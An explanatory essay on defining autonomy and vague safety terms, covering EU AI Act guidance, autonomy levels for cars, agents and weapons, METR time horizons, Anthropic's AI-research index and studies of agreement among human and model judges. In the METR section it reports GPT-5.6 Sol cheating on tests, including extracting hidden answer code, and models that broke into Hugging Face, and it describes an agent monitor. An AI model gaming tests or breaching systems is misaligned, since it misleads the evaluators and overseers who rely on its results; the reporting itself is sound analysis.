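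This is a very low minimum. According to the European Commission, a system that needs manual input still has some independence if it generates an output that no human controls manually or specifies exactly. A program that translates one sentence when a user clicks a button, and then stops, therefore counts as autonomous, although it is near the bottom of all four scales. The word "reasonable" suggests that a system could have some independence but too little to count as autonomous, though the guidelines contain no example of such a system.

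The condition probably does not exclude any software, though it does exclude a crane that moves only when its driver pulls a lever. When someone types 37 × 48 into a pocket calculator, it produces 1,776, a number the user neither controlled nor specified. The Commission also counts an expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that humans have encoded, if it produces a recommendation on its own. It is therefore hard to exclude the calculator on the ground that its programmer fixed the answer in advance by writing the rules of multiplication.

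The calculator is not an AI system because it fails another of the Act's conditions, that a system must "infer" how to generate its outputs. The Commission relies on this condition for nearly all its exclusions, including spreadsheets, databases that filter customers, and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. It also excludes a traditional chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules, even though the program chooses every move without human help and is clearly more independent than the translation program. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", which may mean that the autonomy condition adds nothing to the inference condition.

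The autonomy condition excludes very few systems, but this causes few problems because the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems anyway. The Commission also says that the level of autonomy matters when a provider plans human oversight. A scale of autonomy would be useful for that, but the guidelines don't provide one.

The European Commission says that no one should apply the definition "mechanically" and wants each system assessed on its specific characteristics. It also rejects an exhaustive list. This is a sensible response to open texture, since future systems may not resemble any of the Commission's examples. But a supplier whose program closely resembles an excluded one can't be certain that the exclusion applies. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Commission promised in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) to update them as new cases arise.

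### Levels for cars and software agents

Engineers who need more than a yes-or-no answer often divide autonomy into levels. The best-known scheme is J3016, a technical standard for vehicles from the engineering association SAE International. Its six levels depend on how a human and the car divide the work of driving.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes at most | Drives |
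| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects errors |
| 3 | Drives by itself under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself under certain conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

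The boundaries between the upper levels depend on questions with fairly clear answers, so no one has to decide how much independence is "reasonable". Levels 2 and 3 differ in who has to watch the road, levels 3 and 4 in who has to act when something goes wrong, and levels 4 and 5 in whether the car works only in certain places or conditions.

One weakness of the scheme is that J3016 assigns a level by what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, rather than by how well it performs. A car that can cross a whole city without the driver touching the wheel is at level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for a driver who watches the road at all times. A shuttle that carries luggage across one car park at walking pace, and stops safely by itself if a sensor fails, is at level 4. The levels rank the two correctly by who is responsible for safety, but most people would say that the car can do far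 more by itself. SAE International discourages calling vehicles "autonomous", partly because people use the word in so many ways.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes similar levels for AI agents. It defines five, according to whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can do little more than watch and switch the agent off. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy by making it ask for permission.

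In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues instead rank autonomy by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between fixed paths, calls tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

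These two schemes can also disagree. Suppose a hospital uses a model to send each incoming email to one of three departments, and nobody checks the results. Feng and colleagues would class the user as an observer, their highest level, but Mitchell and colleagues would rank the system near the bottom because the model only chooses between fixed paths. A programming agent that writes and runs its own code, but asks an engineer to approve every important step, is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scheme and below the top of Feng and colleagues'. A law that required extra safeguards for "level 5 agents" would have to specify which scheme it was using.

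### Weapons that select their own targets

Governments have argued for more than ten years about which weapons are autonomous. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, blinding lasers and other arms. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), some military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

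An earlier draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a controversy over adding "identify". A weapon must perform every listed function to be covered, so an extra verb can only narrow the category. A gun that fires at anything warm arguably selects and engages targets but doesn't identify them, so its owner could argue that a definition with "identify" excludes it. Reaching Critical Will reports that the Chair later put "identify" back and replaced "user" with "operator".

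The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that conducts the talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this description, a weapon is still autonomous if a human sets the target's parameters, and it can be "lethal" even if it only damages objects.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Chair told a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Before the adoption, he put on record how the group understood the new description of an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. This is the opposite of the choice in J3016. Under the group's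 description, a ship's gun that can find and shoot down missiles by itself would be an autonomous weapon even if its manufacturer intended a sailor to approve every shot.

The Chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they only name a category and the system chooses targets within it, the weapon is still autonomous. A missile that may attack any tank in a valley would therefore be covered, while one sent against six tanks that an officer has picked out might not be. If two more tanks join the six before the missile arrives, it is unclear whether the officer determined the group that the missile attacks.

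Campaigners define the term differently. A joint statement in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". An officer might approve 60 targets an hour from a list that software has compiled from drone images, using a weapon that can't fire without her approval. She intervenes in every attack, so the experts' draft apparently excludes the weapon. The campaigners' wording could include or exclude it, because her approval is human input but the choice of targets depends almost entirely on the sensors.

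The experts' draft deals with such cases through a separate requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This requirement is open-ended, but the draft makes it more concrete by treating several scales of autonomy separately. Under the draft, states should limit how long and where a weapon operates, which types of targets it may attack and how many attacks it may carry out. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human. Drafters of rules for AI agents could likewise set separate limits on duration, permissions and goals, without first agreeing on how autonomous an agent is overall.

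States may still change the description, and agreeing on it has not led them to agree on a treaty. Turkey accepted it as "descriptive" and put on record that references to control don't require constant direct human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument, which 163 states had called for.

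### METR's time horizon

Nobody has a standard test for all four scales, but evaluators often quote a number that seems to measure the length of unaided work. The nonprofit METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR hired programmers and timed them, as Understanding AI explains. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes them about eight hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a day.

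METR then fits a curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human *t* hours, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

A METR time horizon is easy to misread as running time, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns. A model might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes. Ftrain quotes an Anthropic study that compares a METR horizon of nearly five hours with use of the company's programming tool, Claude Code, where only one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 42 minutes. According to the study, METR tests what a model can do without human interaction, while real users interrupt the model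 and it stops to ask them questions. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that, according to METR, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had worked unaided for that long.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different horizons. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

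An invented example shows why cheating has such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a human eight hours. It solves five properly, cheats on four and fails one. If *k* is 1, the horizon is eight hours times the ratio of successes to failures. The table compares this example with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How a cheating attempt counts | Successes and failures in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
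|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 5 and 5 | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 5 and 1 | 40 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | 9 and 1 | 72 hours | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest because the rows define "success" differently, although the model's behaviour is the same in each. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a company that wants to know whether a model can write working software. A program that passes a test because the model found the answer is useless for that purpose. Somebody who wants to know whether a model could break into a computer system might count the same attempt as a success, because finding a flaw in the test environment is part of that skill. The models that broke into Hugging Face were apparently also looking for the answers to a test.

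Even with cheating counted as failure, the true horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 40 hours. Testing on more long tasks would probably narrow this range, but it would not settle which meaning of "success" to use. "Cheating" also has borderline cases. If a task only says "make the tests pass", it is unclear whether a model that writes special code for each test has used a disallowed strategy. METR believes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

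METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Who leads the research at Anthropic

Time horizons come from artificial tests, whereas an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 measures how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most for the result. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads",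 meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

In August Claude led 26 per cent of the work, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. An AI at AL5 would therefore also choose its goals, while the lower levels differ mostly in how much of the work the AI does and how closely a human directs it.

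Claude also made the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but two versions of Claude may well interpret "leading" a task in the same way.

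The report compares the scale with the J3016 levels for cars, but the scale's boundaries are less clear. J3016 classifies cars by who has to watch the road, whereas a rater of Anthropic's research has to distinguish "large chunks" of a task from "most" of it. This could affect the result considerably, because more than 64 per cent of the work is at AL3, just below the boundary. If a quarter of that work is borderline, a slightly more generous rater would put about 42 per cent of the work above the boundary instead of 26. The rise since February is probably too large to come from generous ratings alone, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

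NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports on an outside review by METR, which examined internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. The review measured the pace of improvement, so it doesn't settle how autonomous the AI was. A company could double its pace with AI that only collaborates, if the AI works fast enough.

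The word "supervises" in the definition of AL4 is also unclear, because a researcher who approves every step and one who reads only the final result could both count as supervising. A task could stay at AL4 for years while its supervisor did less and less. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, employees supervise the agents they use. An automated monitor also checks all the agents' actions before they take effect and blocks about one in 47,000. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

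## How far people and language models agree when they apply these terms

Diver suggested giving a rule to a sample of readers and counting how often they reach the same verdict. Researchers have since run similar tests with safety engineers, law students and language models. If readers often disagree, a company can't predict its duties, because they depend on which official reads its report. Developers now also use language models to check whether other models' answers comply with written principles.

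### Kappa and entropy

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two inspectors each read the same 100 incident reports and each call ten of them serious. They agree on 90 reports, five that both call serious and 85 that neither does. Two inspectors who picked their ten reports at random would still agree on about 82 per cent:

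0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The inspectors' kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had called half the reports serious and they had agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for three or more raters.

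Kappa describes a whole set of cases. Entropy can show how divided a panel is on a single case. If *pᵢ* is the share of judges who give verdict *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, and a panel that splits evenly on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1. For five judges, the two possible splits give:

4–1: −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

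3–2: −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

A single dissenter raises the entropy to almost three quarters of its maximum. Entropy is not corrected for chance agreement, and neither measure shows whether the majority is right.

### Engineers who rate the same hazard

Under ISO 26262, a hazard's integrity level depends on how engineers rate its severity, exposure and controllability. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested whether explicit rules would bring these ratings closer together. Twelve experts in three groups rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour. The events were a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist and unintended braking. The experts worked in four 25-minute rounds, and some changed groups after the first and third. Before the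 third round, they received tables of rules for severity and controllability.

The table shows the levels that the three groups chose. "None" means that ordinary quality management is enough and ISO 26262 adds no requirements.

| Round | Rules | Collision | Unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | None, A, B |
| 2 | No | None, C, C | None, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
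| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups would have demanded the second-strictest development process to prevent a collision, while the third would have demanded nothing special. The rules did not help at first. All three groups had given the collision the highest severity rating in the second round, but two of them chose a lower one once they had the rules. One likely reason is that the severity table depends on speed, and the description of the collision didn't include one, so each group had to assume it. For a pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres an hour, the table gives a severity of 1 if the pod travels at 10 kilometres an hour, 2 at 15 and 3 at 20.

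Ratings of controllability varied more with the rules than without them. ISO 26262 defines controllability by whether the driver or other people at risk can avoid the harm, but the pod had no driver, steering wheel or pedals. This looks like a case of open texture, because an assumption behind the normal use of the term had failed. Khastgir and colleagues provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than the other two.

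Even the agreement in the last round was partly accidental. All three groups gave unintended braking level A, but one rated the severity of the braking higher than the others did and reached the same level because its other ratings differed too. Khastgir and colleagues concluded that the rules reduced variation, but added that rules must be exhaustive or well explained. The evidence for a reduction is weak because the study had only three groups and two events. No group continued without the rules for comparison, so the extra rounds of discussion may have caused the final agreement.

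The cost of a stricter level can also lead two engineers to rate a hazard differently, even if they understand "controllable" in the same way, when one of them has to stay within a budget.

Agreement can be much higher when raters judge recorded events. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two analysts used a coding manual to decide whether each of 59 events involved faulty procedures, a faulty interface or a combination of the two. Their kappas for the three categories ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. They disagreed about eight events, typically because a report mentioned a poor interface without clearly identifying it as a cause. The comparison with the pod is loose, since the categories were different and the analysts had a manual from the start. Still, they didn't have to imagine how an accident would unfold, a task that was also the main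 difficulty for the judges in *Johnson*.

Such disagreements often don't appear in published data. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a benchmark, or standard test, for language models that assess hazards in cars. Its annotators trained on shared definitions and difficult examples, two safety engineers then reviewed every case, and adjudication settled the final ratings. This process is good for removing mistakes, but it leaves only one correct answer for each hazard. If Khastgir's experts had produced such a benchmark from their second round, a model that chose "none" for the collision would probably have been marked wrong, even though one group of the experts had chosen it too.

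### Law students who look for unclear words

Readers often differ over which terms they notice are unclear, even before they consider a borderline case. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, asked 20 law students, working in pairs, to mark the open-textured words in parts of four European laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student read about 5,000 words. The study counted ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts as open texture.

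When the students worked alone, their average kappa was only 0.24. They then reviewed the words their partners had marked but they had not, and could add any they thought belonged on their own lists. This raised the average to 0.70. The study's abstract reports only the 0.70 figure.

The increase probably has two causes. A student can easily overlook a word like "periodically" in a long text and correct the oversight later, but a student may also accept a partner's word to be polite or to finish sooner. Guitton and colleagues checked for careless answers by asking why each word was open-textured, and found that students gave the various reasons about as often in both rounds. This makes random approval less likely, but students who simply trusted their partners could have produced the same pattern. The figure of 0.24 is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know whether two companies reading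 a law separately will find the same words unclear.

The students also rated how open-textured each word was, from 1 to 5. In the second round, partners' ratings of words they had both marked differed by 1.26 on average. Guitton and colleagues considered this difference small, but ratings chosen at random would differ by only 1.6 on average. The students therefore agreed much better on which words were unclear than on how unclear they were.

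Agreement was higher on the coarser question of whether a clause contains any open-textured term at all. Guitton and colleagues compared the students' list with an earlier one by two law students and two of the researchers. In the earlier list, 59.9 per cent of clauses were marked as containing such a term, compared with 65.9 per cent in the students' list. Kappa between the two was 0.75. A clause can contain several open-textured terms, so two readers can agree that it contains at least one without having noticed the same one.

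### Five models and 56 rules

Developers need far more judgements than human readers can supply. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. In the original version of the method, a model uses these principles to criticise and compare answers, and the developer trains on the results. If the model counts only physical injury as "harm" in one case but includes humiliation in the next, the training becomes inconsistent.

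*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much can depend on the way a model interprets "harm". The researchers asked GPT-4 to play a robot that operates a lift and may not injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift for their safety, but later let them out on the ground that further confinement would do more harm than good.

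For their main experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules, such as "minimize existential risks for humanity", from Claude's constitution. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models gave conflicting judgments in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one that requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did so in more than 85 per cent.

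These numbers sound worse than they may be, because a panel of five easily loses unanimity. If each model departs at random from a shared verdict in 13 per cent of conversations, all five agree in only about half:

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

By comparison, five judges who tossed coins would fail to agree unanimously in about 94 per cent of conversations (15 out of 16). The rates for the two worst rules are fairly close to that, although these rates alone don't show whether the judges usually split 4–1 or 3–2.

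Some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule is relevant at all. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and gets one. The rule about equality requires an answer to "clearly recognize" a right to equal treatment. One judge might pass the recipe because it discriminates against nobody, while another might fail it because it doesn't recognise that right, even though they agree completely about what equality is. Existing methods don't explicitly check whether a rule applies to a situation, as He and colleagues point out.

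They also tested how the models weigh a rule's wording against its purpose, the issue that divided Hart and Fuller. They asked each model to judge with a narrow reading based on the text, with a broad reading based on the purpose, and without any instruction. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the verdict without instructions usually matched the broad one. All five models favoured the broad reading on average, but most favoured the narrow one for a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. A drafter therefore can't assume that a model will treat every rule the same way.

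### Interpretive instructions and rewritten rules

He and his colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell all five models how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on methods that American courts use to read statutes, and tested them on the five rules that had divided the panel most. For each of these rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over the rule that an answer should "minimize assumptions about the user", but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

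Judges who share a method can agree and still be wrong, so someone has to decide which method suits the rule. In *Yates*, a panel of strict textualists would have agreed that a fish is a "tangible object", but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was not one under the statute at issue.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues gave a single judge model each of the 12 interpretive instructions in turn, so that it acted as 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the search favoured those the interpreters disagreed on least. One version of the method also penalised large changes to the text. The table shows the best results for the five rules the 12 interpreters had disagreed on most, with the average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

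| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
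| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions in disagreement are large, but the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a prohibition. The soup recipe complies with each prohibition, but whether it "opposes" torture is doubtful. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from ambiguity about what the rule requires of harmless answers, which is easier to remove than vagueness about what counts as cruelty.

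The revised rule may also allow responses that the original did not. A neutral description of medieval torture devices satisfies the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture, but it arguably breaks the original because it doesn't oppose torture either. Seven people compared the wordings, and for each of these revisions, most saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule's meaning and that better agreement does not guarantee the result the rule-maker intended.

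Low entropy is a poor goal by itself, since a rule that every answer must contain at least one word would have zero entropy. The last two revisions in the table may have scored so well because the judge now passes nearly every conversation, or fails nearly every one. The same judge model also guided the rewriting and measured its success, so the results don't show whether five different models, or five people, would agree on the new rules.

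### Three judges of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave, includes explanations and examples that a short list of principles lacks. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three models the whole document and asked them to judge whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

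These figures fit together. The three pairs agreed 72.25 per cent of the time on average, and the judges flagged 40 per cent of answers on average. The expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, and

κ = (0.7225 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.42

The published percentages imply that o3 flagged but Claude passed about 10 per cent of all answers, while Claude flagged but o3 passed about 22.5 per cent. If the judges differed only in how strictly they applied the same idea of compliance, o3, the more lenient one, should have flagged almost nothing that Claude passed. A regulator therefore could not make them agree just by making one of them more lenient. Either they respond to different features of an answer, or they apply their own cut-offs inconsistently.

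Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight. They describe three cases in detail:

- A parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude thought that leaving out established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy.
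- A user asked how a bank's lending algorithm works, and the answer gave a simplified example. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 considered it financial advice that needed a disclaimer.
- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in youth slang, and the model declined. Gemini approved because the Spec allows a model to push back politely, but Claude objected because the Spec also allows users to have their own texts transformed.

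The first case is ambiguous because "accurate" can mean "free of falsehoods" or "free of misleading gaps". The second seems to be a case of vagueness about what counts as "advice". In the third, two provisions of the Spec conflict, and defining either more precisely would not settle which should prevail. All three would count the same way in the kappa, but each needs a different fix.

The figure of 0.42 also reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases and counted the verdicts. They generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, so everyday requests would probably produce more agreement. Judges could answer "ambiguous", but they counted this as a flag, just like "non-compliant". A judge that called a case borderline was therefore counted as agreeing with one that found a clear violation and disagreeing with one that found none.

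How a company combines the judges' verdicts can matter more than which model it uses as a judge. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models behaved most differently from one another, a majority of the judges flagged the answers of all five models as violations in 9.7 per cent of cases. If one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer, the figure was 49.4 per cent. A company and a critic could therefore report very different violation rates from the same verdicts.

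Both panels consist of models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Newer models may make fewer careless mistakes, but greater skill alone would not settle whether a curriculum with gaps is "accurate".

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. When "Depends" and "Equal Preference" were allowed as answers, the models chose one of them in 48 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. The experiment concerned values rather than compliance with rules, but it suggests that forcing a yes or no can make a model look much more decided than it is. It would be useful to repeat the experiments on rules with "borderline" as a separate verdict.

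### Ambiguity collapse

He and colleagues treat disagreement between judges mainly as a fault to reduce. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, see it as a sign that a rule has several reasonable readings. They worry more about a model picking one reading and presenting it as the answer, which they call ambiguity collapse. They use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well as multiple meanings.

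One example is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages refer to such acts. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", the librarian doesn't learn that the case was doubtful or what the arguments were on each side.

People also choose one reading when they have to decide a case, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. A few models answer an enormous number of questions, so one model's tendencies can spread widely. Users may take a model's confident answer as final, whereas they would discuss a colleague's opinion. A court or agency usually follows a known procedure, gives its reasons and allows an appeal, while a model's interpretation has no such safeguards.

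Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several harms that can follow when a model chooses a single reading of a contested term. People may stop thinking about what the term should mean, and the authority to define it may pass from courts and the public to the companies that build models. A user may mistake the model's value judgement for a neutral description. Over time, one reading could become the default because other documents and systems reuse it. The researchers don't claim that every such choice is harmful, since a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. Their paper is conceptual, and they call for empirical work to measure these harms.

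The argument is strongest for contested concepts. When the parents and their son disagree about whether a chatbot harmed him by changing his religious views, a model's answer of "harmful" favours the parents, and the son has good reason to ask who authorised that judgement. The argument is weaker for ordinary vagueness. If doctors only need everyone to use the same limit for a serious delay, a model that always uses 60 minutes may be better than five models with five limits, provided that someone with authority has approved the limit and people can look it up.

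Gur-Arieh and colleagues probably also read too much into one of He and colleagues' results. They take the disagreement in 85 per cent of conversations as a sign that reasonable people differ about what benefits humanity. But the rule required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and two judges who agree about what benefits humanity could still disagree about whether a soup recipe indicates such a desire.

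They propose that models show several readings side by side, and that developers sometimes reward a model for declining to decide. They also describe Dave Wilner's method for content policies, in which a model judges the same case under several paraphrases of a policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the policy's writers. This method makes good use of inconsistency, but it can miss cases where the model habitually gives every paraphrase the same one-sided reading.

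### What disagreement and agreement can show

Judges may disagree about a term for reasons other than vagueness. In the experiments, the law students overlooked words, the engineers may have assumed different speeds, and the judges of the curriculum used different senses of "accurate". Judges may also have different values, or an interest in the outcome.

Some of these explanations are easy to test. Asking a judge the same question again, with the first verdict hidden, shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Specifying the facts, such as the pod's speed, removes disagreements about the scenario. Inconsistent verdicts can reveal mistakes, such as when a judge calls a 30-minute delay serious but a 50-minute delay acceptable for the same patient. If careful judges who accept the same facts still disagree, vagueness becomes a more plausible explanation, but a difference in values also has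 to be ruled out.

Agreement among judges is stronger evidence that a verdict is correct when the judges err independently. Suppose five models each misjudge 20 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together in only 0.2⁵ of cases, or about 1 in 3,125. If they learned the same mistakes from similar training data, they could agree on every case and still all be wrong in one case out of five. The panel used by He and colleagues included two Qwen models and two Gemma models, so its five votes were probably weaker evidence than five independent votes would have been.

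Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between models might be more troubling than disagreement, because it creates an illusion that only one reading is correct. That concern is reasonable for terms like "fair", but a safety rule needs unanimous verdicts on clear cases. Every model should classify an explosion that kills ten workers as a harm. A company can test its judges by mixing clear cases, with answers that people settled in advance, into their material. If the judges all get one wrong, they share an error that no measure of agreement would have revealed. This method doesn't work for borderline cases, because they have no settled answer to compare with.

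## When a model's concepts do not match the human terms

Testing a judge with clear cases reveals errors only on similar cases. A model that judges every test case correctly may still sort other cases by features that have little to do with harm. AI researchers call the categories that an agent or model uses to describe the world its ontology. An ontological mismatch is a difference between a model's internal categories and those that human terms express. This problem is separate from vagueness but can make vagueness harder to deal with.

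### Three gaps in "harm"

Human assessors disagree about borderline cases, such as a user who feels anxious for an evening after a chatbot gives them a cruel answer. A rule that anxiety counts as harm only if it lasts a week, for example, would make them agree.

A model can also draw the boundary of a word in a different place than people do. Suppose a content filter treats a text as harmful if it mentions blood, pain or killing. It blocks a nurse's question about how to draw blood from a frightened child, but passes a friendly letter designed to trick a pensioner out of her savings. The assessors have no doubts about either text, so giving them a more precise definition would not improve the filter.

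A model can use a distinction that people have no word for. Suppose a developer discovers that its companion chatbot distinguishes certain conversations from the rest. After these conversations, users write unusually short messages for about three weeks and then return to normal. They are not sadder, more bored or more tired than other users. It is unclear whether the conversations harmed them, partly because nobody has had a reason to ask. A rule that lists depression, anxiety and dependence would not cover this change, even though the distinction may affect what the chatbot writes.

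The assessors need to stipulate what the term means, and the filter needs better training. The developer has to find out what the conversations have in common before anyone can decide whether to regulate them. Disagreement between models, such as the three judges of OpenAI's Model Spec, can indicate mismatched concept boundaries.

### Why an agreed definition may not reach the model

The argument that mismatch compounds vagueness has three premises and a conclusion:

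1. People extend a term to new cases in similar ways, because they share purposes and habits of comparison.
2. A model can match every labelled case while relying on other features.
3. Safety claims concern cases beyond the labelled ones.
4. Therefore, a sharpening that people have agreed on need not govern what the model, or a monitor built on its internal states, picks out.

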